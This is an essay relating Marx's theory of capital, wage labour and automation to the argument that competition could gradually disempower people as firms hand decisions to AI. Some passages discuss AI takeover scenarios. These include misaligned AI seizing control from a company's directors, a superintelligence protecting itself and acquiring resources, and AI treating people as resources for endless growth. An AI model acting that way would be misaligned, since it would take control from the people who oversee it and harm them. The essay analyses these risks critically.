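The developers' proposals would restrict perhaps half a dozen companies, whereas the pressure to delegate decisions to AI affects almost every firm. A law could require the furniture company and all its rivals to hold weekly board meetings and have a human sign every large decision. But directors could comply in name only, as mill owners did with the early Factory Acts. They could meet for five minutes every Monday and sign whatever the system had prepared. Such a law would be harder to enforce than limits on working hours, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a director has thought about a factory closure.

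Limiting AI developers could help the directors more than a law about meetings would. If no supplier sold a system that was better than people at running a furniture company, the directors would lose little by continuing to run it themselves, and their rivals would be in the same position. One agreement among a few developers could replace separate rules for thousands of firms. But the furniture company's shareholders would then depend on an agreement they had no part in making, and each developer would gain by breaking it.

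## Whether capital can do without human owners and workers

An agreement among AI developers might keep people in jobs and on company boards. Without one, AI systems could end up doing all the work and making all the decisions. Marx defined capital partly by wage labour, so in his terms an economy without workers may contain no capital at all. It may therefore be a mistake to describe this outcome as his theory taken to its conclusion, with capital ruling everyone and no longer needing people.

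### No capital without wages

In "Results of the Direct Production Process", Marx writes that among free people there is no surplus value without a wage system, and that without surplus value there is "no capital and no capitalist". He mocks economists who equate capital with cotton, or with tools and raw materials. He compares this to thinking that four legs and a velvet cover make a chair a throne, when it is a throne only because a monarch has subjects. By the same reasoning, a spindle is capital only while its owner employs wage workers to use it.

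In this theory, machines can't take the workers' place, because a machine passes on only the value it already has. Suppose a machine costs £100,000 and makes 100,000 units before it wears out, so it passes on £1 to each unit. If the materials for a unit cost 50p, the unit is worth £1.50, which is what the owner spent. A machine can increase the surplus that workers produce, as in the example of the ten-hour day, but only if there are workers whose wages can fall.

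In Marx's theory, the machine is worth £100,000 because people worked to build it. Under full automation, other machines would build it from ore that machines dug up, so it would contain no human labour and have no value to pass on. Marx says this of wind, water and metal still in the ground, which help to make useful things without adding to their value. The units would then be worth nothing in Marx's sense, however much people wanted them.

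The owner could still charge for them. Marx accepted that uncultivated land can have a price even though no labour produced it. But she would make money as a landlord does, by owning something that others need.

### How a factory without workers could make a profit

Marx's theory can easily explain how one automated factory makes a profit in an economy full of workers. *Lights Out*, Socialist Standard's answer to a reader's question about factories that can run in the dark, cites the third volume of *Capital*, where Marx argues that different investments tend to earn the same average rate of profit.

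In a simple example, two factories each cost £100 to run. The first spends £80 on machines and materials and £20 on wages, and its workers produce £20 of surplus value. The second spends all £100 on machines and produces no surplus value. If the first earned 20% and the second nothing, investors would move their money to businesses like the first. Competition would then lower the first factory's prices, and the second's would rise, until each earned about £10. The automated factory's profit would come from surplus that the other factory's workers had produced.

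Factories can't all profit this way. If nine out of ten had no workers, the same £20 of surplus would be spread across £1,000 of investment, and each factory would earn £2. If the tenth factory automated too, there would be no surplus to share, and Marx's theory implies that profit would disappear.

Ordinary economics doesn't lead to this conclusion. If the £100,000 machine wears out in a year and investors can earn 5% elsewhere, they will buy it only if its output brings in at least £105,000 after the cost of materials, or £1.05 per unit. If each unit brought in more, more investors would buy machines and the price would fall, but competition wouldn't keep the amount below £1.05 for long. The 5p above the cost of the machine is profit, and it doesn't depend on anyone having worked.

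The economist Ian Steedman made the point for a whole economy in *Robots and Capitalism*, a reply to Tessa Morris-Suzuki. She had argued that automated manufacturing could stay profitable only while people still designed the software, and she expected firms to automate that work too, so the profits would be temporary. Steedman imagines three industries that use up all their software and hardware in each period.

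| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | 5 units of software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 8 units of hardware |
| Consumption goods | 1 | 2 | 1 unit of consumption goods |

The economy uses up five units of software and eight of hardware, replaces them, and has one unit of consumption goods left over. In the first version, only the software industry needs workers, and their wages buy half of that unit. The owners take the other half, for a profit rate of 13.31%. In the second version, no industry needs workers. Surplus value is zero, but the owners take the whole unit and their profit rate rises to 31.73%.

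Steedman concludes that full automation would show the limits of Marx's theory of value, not of capitalism. Some Marxists still defend the theory. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, argues that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit, rejecting the objection that people and machines produce it jointly. But anyone who defends the theory has to explain where the owners' unit of consumption goods comes from in an economy where nobody works. A Marxist could say that it isn't profit in Marx's sense, but the owners could still consume it.

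Steedman's example does not explain why the profit should go to the owners. *Technical change and productivity change* (Bhandari 1999), a message to an economists' mailing list, describes profit in a totally automated economy as the share that owners demand by right of ownership. An owner in Steedman's second economy is richer than before, but her income depends entirely on other people, or machines, respecting her ownership rights.

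### Could an AI system be a worker?

Capital in Marx's sense would survive full automation if the machines themselves counted as workers. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff ask whether this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn to do almost any kind of work).

Marx thought that only people could labour. A spider may spin a more regular thread than a weaver, but it can't plan a different cloth. According to Non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed summary of the book, the three writers think Marx made this distinction too sharply. On his account, human labour is special because people can turn from one task to another and change how they do it. A system that can only recognise faces lacks this ability, however well it performs, but a general AI would have it.

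To create value, however, an AI system would have to own its ability to work and be forced to sell it, like Marx's wage worker. A system that a firm buys and runs is a machine in Marx's sense, even if it can do every job in the building. The book imagines a system that is a legal person and sells its work for a wage, which it needs to buy electricity and computing power.

The distinction could be a fine one in the A-corp described earlier, whose owner might let an AI manager use £300,000 a year for its own projects. If the manager had to spend that money on computing power to keep running, it would look much like a wage worker. If the owner paid the electricity bill directly, the electricity would be more like hay for a horse. The company could make the same products in both cases, but it would contain capital in Marx's sense only in the first case.

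An AI system that earned a wage could save it and buy shares, which would add to the leakage described earlier. So this way of saving Marx's theory allows capital to continue, but it gives human owners another reason to worry.

According to the book's description, AI will make humanity obsolete, or turn people into "transhumans working for a wage", unless a communist revolution prevents it. But the argument about machine labour shows at most that capitalism without human workers is consistent with a revised version of Marx's theory.

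Other Marxists doubt that AI will get that far. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital’s Ecology*, Lohmann (2026) treats the promise that "scaling" (building ever larger models) will lead to general AI as false propaganda. He draws attention instead to the energy, water, minerals and unpaid work that AI requires. AI also requires plenty of paid work, and Non.copyriot mentions the people in India, Indonesia and Venezuela who clean training data. AI has depended on such labour so far, but it may not always, since developers have strong reasons to automate data cleaning as well.

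### Capital as a process of its own

The French Marxist Jacques Camatte held that capital had become independent of human will, including the will of its owners. In *Capital and community*, he reads Marx as starting from how things appear under capitalism and then uncovering what lies behind them. But Camatte thinks an appearance can become independent of the reality that produced it, and must then be studied in its own right.

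Interest can make money seem to grow by itself. A saver puts £100 in a bank and has £104 a year later. The £4 may come from a bakery that borrowed the money and from the bakers who worked there, but neither the saver nor a trader in the bank's shares needs to know about them.

Camatte's claim describes well how finance looks, but finance can seem independent without being so. If the bakers stop work and the bakery fails, the bank may not be able to pay the saver. The claim would be more literally true of an automated economy, in which the saver's £4 came from a bakery with no bakers. Even then, the bakery would need flour and somebody who wanted bread.

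The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and identifies capital with machine intelligence. He sees AI as the culmination of a long process in which capital funds technology that produces more capital. People have sustained this process, but it could continue without them, and Land welcomes its escape from human control.

On this view, capital can continue without wage labour because Land has changed what "capital" means. Marx defines it as a relation between people who own and people who work, while Land defines it as a self-reinforcing process that needs neither group. Land's definition is too broad to settle much. A bacterial colony also turns nutrients into more of itself, and nobody calls it capital. Without some role for prices, property or investment, it is hard to say why Land's process should count as capitalism rather than as machines reproducing. Even if Land is right about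 where the process leads, that is no reason to welcome it.

### Marx on the end of capital

Marx once suggested that machines would bring capital to an end. In a passage of the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks from 1857 and 1858, usually called *The Fragment on Machines*, he describes factories in which the worker steps aside and becomes a "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on how long people work than on the state of science. But capital still measures wealth by labour time, because its profits come from labour. Capital therefore "works towards its own dissolution", Marx writes, and eventually "production based on exchange value breaks down".

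Marx didn't imagine that work would disappear, though the passage looks like a prediction about AI. He calls labour indispensable but subordinate. He expected workers to take over the surplus they produced and to shorten the working day by using the machines, which would stay just as useful after they stopped being capital. He quotes an anonymous pamphlet of 1821 that called a nation truly wealthy when people worked 6 hours instead of 12.

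Marxists disagree about how seriously to take this. *Marx after Marxism*, an essay that draws on Postone and the German writer Robert Kurz, treats the passage as the best-known statement of an absolute limit to capital's expansion. Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, regards it as a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*. The workshop example from *Capital* supports Heinrich, since each owner still made a daily surplus of a shilling after the new method had halved the labour in each article. Using less labour for each product doesn't destroy profit as long as workers still produce more than their wages. The passage is more convincing about an economy where nobody works, a case Marx didn't describe.

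Marx expected workers to benefit from the breakdown of capitalism because they would bring it about. But if they had already lost their jobs and most of their bargaining power by then, owners might keep the machines. The economy would no longer be capitalist by Marx's definition, but it could be even more unequal than the one it replaced.

### The cargo and the bill of lading

Most of these arguments concern workers, but Marx also quotes an 1839 passage about owners by the English socialist J. F. Bray. Bray accepts that a man who digs needs a shovel as much as he needs his own labour, but denies that he needs somebody to own the shovel. If every capitalist in the United Kingdom suddenly vanished, he writes, none of the capital would vanish with them. He compares the difference between capital and the capitalist to the difference between a ship's cargo and its bill of lading, the document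 used to establish who may collect the cargo.

Bray argued that workers could produce without capitalists. His argument extends further in an automated economy, where production would need neither workers nor capitalists. For example, a power station that ran itself would supply just as much electricity after its shareholders died.

Marx didn't fully agree with Bray. He used the passage against economists who equated capital with tools, because on their definition Bray was right and capitalists were unnecessary. In the *Grundrisse*, he answers socialists who say that "we need capital, but not the capitalist". He says that any particular capitalist can lose her capital to someone else, but that without some capitalist facing the worker, the capital is only a set of things. If Bray's capitalists vanished and nobody replaced them, their shovels would no longer be capital.

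Economists of Marx's time had another reply to Bray. Nassau Senior called capital "abstinence", because its owner could have spent the money but waited. On this view, the 5p profit on each unit from the £100,000 machine is the owner's reward for waiting. But a firm that reinvests all its profits doesn't need anyone else to wait. If it had no human owners to satisfy, it might accept a return of 2% and sell its units at 2p above cost, while firms that had to offer their investors 5% still added 5p. The people who had waited to fund the first machines could then lose business to such firms.

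### Firms that trade only with one another

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined an economy of such firms in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he says was inspired by Land. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars, which take children to football practice. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces each of them with machines because it is profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms, until eventually nothing the company does serves a human purpose.

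This resembles the production web, but Alexander is more interested in whether such an economy could sustain itself. In his simplest case, a steel company needs only mining robots, and a robot company needs only steel. They supply each other and keep expanding, although nobody else wants steel or robots.

The Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky described almost the same thing more than a century earlier. He imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one. If the capitalists cared more about growth than about their own consumption, coal and iron would be used to produce more coal and iron until the mines ran out. Burlamaqui (2025), in *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, considers his work still relevant to automation.

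Other Marxists thought the idea absurd. Tugan-Baranovsky had taken it from Marx's tables of how industries supply one another. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Luxemburg objected that such tables prove nothing about real economies, since growth on paper can continue indefinitely. In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), the Bolshevik Bukharin argued that people produce coal and iron eventually to make things like linen, so it would be pointless for the last worker to make coal and iron only for the sake of more coal and iron.

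In Steedman's example, if the owners closed the consumption goods industry and took nothing for themselves, the software and hardware industries could supply each other and both grow by 31.73% each period. So an economy can grow without human buyers, at least on paper. Luxemburg's warning still applies, because real industries run short of ore, energy and land, but that is a different problem from a shortage of customers. Bukharin was right that this growth would be pointless for people, which gives them a reason to stop it, but machines without that reason could continue.

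Alexander doubts that firms would often get into this position. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies or their suppliers, so every firm should serve people directly or indirectly. A closed loop of firms selling only to each other would have to form by accident, unless a rich person paid for one. Automated trade can go wrong by accident, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Small distortions could also add up across a long chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred firms directed 99% of its effort to what its customer wanted, and the losses compounded, only about 37% of the effort at the far end would serve the people at the start.

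One reader of the essay replied that people are harder to replace as consumers than as managers. Even if AI put nearly everyone out of work, the few million very rich people who owned the first AI systems would still want things. This is plausible as long as those owners receive the profits. They would then be the only human customers who mattered, and the economy could grow far beyond anything they could use, with firms, in Alexander's example, fetching them glacier water from Pluto.

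Alexander also expects people to remain "stockholders of last resort", because even if one firm owns another that owns a third, somebody must have invested in the first. He isn't sure this is right, and it explains only how the chain of ownership begins. An owner can leave her company to a foundation, which has a purpose but no shareholders. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. With 0.1% of all wealth, the charity would have little influence at first, but it could gain more by reinvesting its income while people spent theirs.

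A firm may also need shareholders without needing any particular ones. Alexander suggests that an automated company told to maximise shareholder value might do something that killed many of its shareholders, if other automated firms would buy the shares. It would be following its instructions, which covered the value of the shares but not the people who held them, so Bray's distinction here works against the owners.

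A steel company and a robot company could trade without courts if they exchanged goods on the spot. But if the steel company delivers in March and expects its robots in June, it has to trust the robot company or have some way to make it deliver. The two might keep their word if they expected to deal with each other for years, but courts become much more useful when there are thousands of firms, some of which meet only once. Mines also need protection from anyone who wants to seize them.

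At present human governments provide all of this, which gives people some control over even the most automated firm. A court could order it to pay its dividends, and a government could tax it or cut off its electricity. Alexander thinks this control could weaken, because a company that ran on encrypted software and digital currency would be hard for any one country to close. In his most hopeful case, very capable firms set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth. But they would need courts for their own disputes over steel and robots. They might extend the same protection to human shareholders, perhaps because firms also own shares in each other and want all shares to be safe. They could equally well decide that only shares held by firms count.

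## Whether the AI argument adds something new

Marx's theory and the argument for gradual disempowerment both describe an unplanned process in which competition penalises anyone who refuses to take part and the people at the top have less control than they appear to. They mainly differ in who takes over a bankrupt capitalist's customers. In Marx's market it is another capitalist, but in the automated economy that Alexander imagined, it could be a firm that no capitalist owns.

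| | Marx | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What dominates | The need to make capital grow, which competition enforces | Competition that rewards handing decisions to AI, in the economy, culture and the state |
| Who loses | Workers above all, and capitalists who fall behind | Wage earners first, then possibly owners, managers and officials |
| Who benefits | Capitalists as a class | Owners and AI companies at first, perhaps no person in the end |
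| Why people are still needed | Workers produce surplus value, and capitalists invest it | They do whatever AI can't yet do as well |
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, by ending wage labour | Only while they keep enough skill, income and political power |
| Who could stop it | Organised workers | Voters, governments and AI developers, if they act in time |

The last three answers differ because, in Marx's theory, capital needs workers, so workers can stop profits by striking together. Marx expected workers to learn to organise as factories brought them together. In a fully automated economy, a strike would cost employers nothing, and people would have to rely on politics, as *How to Count AIs* predicts.

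Workers' bargaining power isn't constant in Marx's theory either. In *Secular Immiseration*, Moraitis reads Marx as arguing that machinery makes employment increasingly insecure as capitalism matures, because capital grows faster than its demand for labour. On this reading, AI would complete a long-running trend. But needing few workers is very different from needing none, because even a small group can have bargaining power. Fifty signallers can halt a railway by striking, but they would lose that power if the railway ran without workers.

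### The market as a machine

In *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Leggett argued that the corporate market may already be a machine capable of threatening humanity. Leggett counts anything that turns inputs into outputs by following rules as a computer. This includes the entirely mechanical one that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. It also includes a market, which takes what people want to buy and sell as inputs and produces an allocation of resources.

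Leggett gives three reasons why this machine pursues only the highest return on capital. Investors in a limited company can lose only the money they put in, so most of them care only about the return. Company law requires managers to put shareholders first, so an employee who argues for other priorities risks her job. And the corporations that most ruthlessly ignore everything but the return attract more capital and expand. The legal point is too strong, since Anthropic's directors, for example, must weigh other people's interests against those of shareholders. But the point about competition doesn't depend on the legal one.

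Leggett then compares the market with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a dangerous superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Bostrom expects such a system to protect itself and its goal, improve its own thinking and acquire resources. Leggett says the corporate market does all of these, for example protecting itself by rewarding politicians who help it and punishing those who don't.

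Leggett concludes that the market assigns no value to human life except where capital needs people to earn a return. That exception has covered a great deal, because for two centuries capital has needed workers healthy enough to work and customers with money to spend. If AI could do the work, the exception would cover very little. Leggett means the argument to show that the danger is already here, but it also explains how AI could make it much worse.

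Earlier versions of the comparison have the same implication. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) treats corporations as an artificial species. In its gloomiest scenario, people are subjugated but not driven extinct, like chickens and dairy cows. But farmers keep cows for their milk, and would keep far fewer if they could make milk without them. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a blog post from 2013, suggests that pursuing profit was for a long time nearly, but not exactly, the same as improving people's lives. If that is right, AI could do harm without changing what companies aim at, just by making profit possible without people.

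### Whether the resemblance proves anything

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison between corporations and AI to dismiss the fear of AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that such a machine lacks insight, which includes the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. The people who run them have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. So, in his view, when technology billionaires try to imagine superintelligence, they imagine "no-holds-barred capitalism".

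Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them is imaginary. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and fusion power is therefore impossible. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), a post on an economics blog, argues that the comparison supports concern about AI, because if corporations can do so much damage without intending to, it is hard to see why AI couldn't.

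Some of Alexander's readers answered that Chiang was mainly warning about capitalism, and that people could worry about both. Chiang's point about insight helps the argument for gradual disempowerment. If a corporation full of decent people can act as though none of them had a conscience, filling it with decent AI systems might not help either. Chiang's remedy is less convincing. He wants companies to realize that market share isn't everything, but a company that did so alone would be in the same position as the Staffordshire potters, who asked for a law because they didn't trust one another to keep an agreement.

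In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also think the real danger may be capitalism. They argue that if an economy doesn't serve human wellbeing, the AI developed within it probably won't either. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to replace workers with AI and make most people poorer. Hinton blames this on "the capitalist system" rather than on AI.

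Hinton and Leggett both blame capitalism, but Hinton expects a few people to become much richer, while Leggett thinks the market threatens everyone, including owners. O'Neill and colleagues expect inequality to rise, but they also fear that a superintelligent AI trained on the idea of endless growth could come to see people as resources for its own expansion. Companies mostly train AI to do particular jobs, such as writing software, and not to increase a country's output, so something else would have to lead it to pursue endless growth. Competition could do this if the companies that prospered were the ones whose AI pursued profit most single-mindedly.

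### When a machine can do the capitalist's job

Marx's capitalist chooses where to invest, supervises the work and spends some of the profit. Competition limits her choices, but somebody still has to make them. AI could add a way to handle the investing and supervising without her.

Computers already do some of this work. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Salvador Pueyo, 2019) cites a mid-2010s estimate that automated systems determined between half and two-thirds of US share trading. These systems were trading for human owners, but Slate Star Codex gives a reason to expect automation to go further. Human fund managers can take a large cut of what they earn for their clients, so a fund that ran itself would have an advantage even if it picked investments no better. The result could be companies with robot workers and "robot capitalists".

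A machine could do the capitalist's job without taking her income, since savers in an automated fund would still earn returns. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes a world in which all of humanity lives this way, contributing almost nothing and receiving most of what AI produces. Millidge thinks this may be the closest people could come to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but doesn't expect it to happen by default.

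Pueyo suggests how owners could lose the income too. He expects companies that pay profits to households to lose out to companies that don't, such as a foundation-owned company that reinvests everything, because paying out profits leaves less to reinvest.

But companies with human owners can also reinvest everything. Amazon paid no dividends in its first 25 years on the stock market, and its shareholders became rich because the shares rose in value. Pueyo's mechanism therefore threatens owners only to the extent that they want to spend their profits. Foundations have been free to reinvest for centuries and haven't taken over the economy. They have had to find people to run their businesses well without an owner watching, and they can't raise money by selling shares. AI managers might remove the first difficulty, and a foundation that was already rich enough could ignore the second.

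If AI took over, owners as a class could become unnecessary, whereas in Marx's account only particular owners are. A Marxist could reply that this is not new, because shareholders handed the capitalist's job to hired managers long ago. But managers are people who can refuse an order, join a rival or save up and become capitalists themselves, so the job stayed in human hands even when individual owners gave it up.

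In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit compares owners of capital to British kings. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the revenue. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks people at the top of large institutions are often more like servants of the institution than its masters.

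One reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, his son James II was overthrown, and later kings had good reason to give way politely. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. It also differs from the AI case because the power that kings lost went to other people. Still, the royal family kept its castles, so people can lose all their influence and remain very comfortable.

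### Advanced AI without competition

Imagine that one company produces everything with AI and has no rivals, and that its AI does what the directors ask. The example has to exclude rival countries too, because the Soviet Union had little competition between firms but still raced the United States to build weapons.

The directors of this company could stop developing AI for a year and lose only a year's progress. They could make every important decision themselves without losing customers, who would have nowhere else to go. They might still hand decisions to AI because it was less trouble, and eventually forget how to make them, but they could then take as long as they liked to relearn.

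Everyone else would be much less secure. The company wouldn't need their work, and a government that lived on the company's profits wouldn't need their taxes, so they would gain no leverage by withholding either. They might have plenty to eat if the directors were generous or if voters could still control the government.

O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to be much safer in a "post-growth" economy, which would aim at human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of constant growth. They expect this partly because companies would no longer race each other for profit, and partly because AI would have different goals. They want AI to "satisfice", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any of them to the extreme. For example, a system that had to feed a town using a fixed supply of water would have less reason to plough up the parks than one that had to grow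 as much food as possible.

They also propose guaranteed jobs, limits on income and democratic ownership of the AI companies. These proposals would matter even in an economy without competition, because somebody would still have to decide what the machines were used for and who got what they produced.

### Fierce competition without advanced AI

Companies could compete as hard as Marx's workshops did without any machine that can manage a business or replace an experienced worker. The economy of the past two centuries has been close to this. An owner has to match her rivals' prices or go out of business. Workers lose their jobs when somebody invents a better loom, and nobody decides what the economy as a whole should invest in.

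But people would still run every company and own all the wealth. When one company failed, its customers would go to another that also needed workers and managers. Those workers and managers could strike or refuse an order. The government would need taxpayers and soldiers. These conditions let people pass the Factory Acts, though it took decades.

| Loss | AI without competition | Competition without AI | Both |
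|---|---|---|---|
| Owners have to run their firms as their rivals do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Workers can't bargain by refusing to work | Yes | Only partly | Yes |
| The state can do without its citizens' work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Owners have to let AI make their decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Firms without human owners take over the economy | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

Ordinary workers therefore have a lot to fear from advanced AI whether or not companies compete. Owners as a class have much less to fear from either AI or competition alone. Marx's theory explains why competition would press owners to hand over their decisions, but without AI they could hand them only to other people. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because competition is one reason AI is improving so quickly.

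Misaligned AI is an exception, because it could take control from the directors of the single company even though they had no rivals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a scenario in which well-aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of human power. The estimate rests on judgement, but the scenario it rates least likely is the part of the argument that would be most new to a Marxist, and it also has the least support.

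### Owners as possible allies

If owners also stand to lose control, workers who want to slow AI down might find allies among them. The owner of a furniture company who expects to lose control of it to AI has a reason to support limits on AI. Tory landowners likewise had their own reasons for helping to pass the Ten Hours Act.

A business owner has a reason to install AI before her rivals do. Suppose it would add £200,000 a year to her profits. Whether she is 35 or 70, if she refuses, she loses the money and makes almost no difference to how far AI spreads, because thousands of other owners are making the same choice.

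Her age matters more when she decides whether to support a law. If owners would take 30 years to lose control, a law against AI managers would cost a 70-year-old £200,000 a year to prevent something she will probably never see. A 35-year-old would pay the same but could benefit for decades. Older owners tend to be richer, so the people with the most money for lobbying may have the least reason to support the law. They might think differently if they cared about their children's position, or if AI helped people live much longer.

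The people with the most power may not act in time either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if they expect to stay alive and comfortable, they have only a weak selfish reason to stop AI from taking over everything else. It gives a hypothetical example of groups that would accept a 1% higher chance of disaster after 20 years in return for a 5% rise in status before then. Governments might also be unable to check one another's promises. One country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting its code and training data, and neither country would allow that until it had verified the AI doing the inspecting.

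The same post still describes it as puzzling that a few dozen leaders, with honest and extremely capable AI advisers, would fail to make a deal once they saw what was coming. They would have to interact for years, which makes cooperation easier. This is a good reason for optimism about people who run governments or AI developers. But the owner of the furniture company would have no say in their deal, and it might not suit her.

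Owners and workers would want different things from an alliance. A law requiring human directors would protect an owner's position but wouldn't help the clerks she had already dismissed. A tax on AI profits could give those clerks an income, but she would have to help pay for it. Owners and workers might both support slower AI development, though, because it would let owners keep control for longer and let people who are still employed keep their jobs.

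### Conflict and collective action

People who are losing their jobs may fight back without waiting for owners to join them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as "relatively static onlookers". He objects that the many feedback loops in their scenario all make things worse. The scenario has no loop in which, for example, job losses lead to protests, which then lead to laws that save jobs.

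Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to divide people along different lines from Marx's classes. Workers at AI companies and their suppliers could join AI entrepreneurs in an "AI-loyalist" bloc, and people who had lost their jobs or independence could form an opposing bloc. An electrician at a data centre might then side with its shareholders, while a manufacturer put out of business by AI might side with the unemployed.

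This conflict could begin before AI can replace most people. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Expecting to lose control to AI can instead make that outcome less likely, because people may act to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

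Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and machines kept replacing textile workers. He says that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. He also accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it.

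A more encouraging example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won restrictions on how studios could use AI. Jedlička suggests that the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. But the writers succeeded because the studios needed scripts that only they could write. Workers will have the most power to resist while AI is still too limited to replace them, which is also when it is hardest to convince people that the danger is real. If they wait, it becomes more plausible that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution, which is what Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues assume.

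### Speaking for humanity

Marx and Engels complained in the *Communist Manifesto* about German writers who claimed to represent "Man in general, who belongs to no class". Some critics have a similar complaint about warnings that AI threatens humanity. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues that AI development and predictions about it help establish corporations as the main authority in society. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes a Noema magazine essay arguing that the real question about human-level AI is "who benefits from making us believe" it is coming. If all of humanity faces the same danger, a warehouse worker and the company that replaced her appear to be on the same side.

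Chiang considered the suspicion that companies use the fear of AI to distract people from the companies' current conduct, and largely rejected it. Mark Zuckerberg had as much to gain from such a distraction as anyone, but was relaxed about AI. Alexander adds that the theory that AI is dangerous came from Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that billionaires took it up later. A warning can be true even though the people who repeat it may profit from it. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* describes powerful industrialists spending enormous sums on AI even while acknowledging that it could wipe out humanity.

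The word "humanity" is harder to defend. Kulveit and colleagues do distinguish between losing influence and losing the means to live, and they warn that states may neglect citizens whose work they don't need. But saying that humanity is losing influence groups a worker who loses her wages this year with a shareholder who may lose her say after 30 years of rising dividends. The shareholder's loss could still be real and permanent. But by the time she has a strong reason to resist, the worker who could once have helped her by going on strike may no longer have a job.
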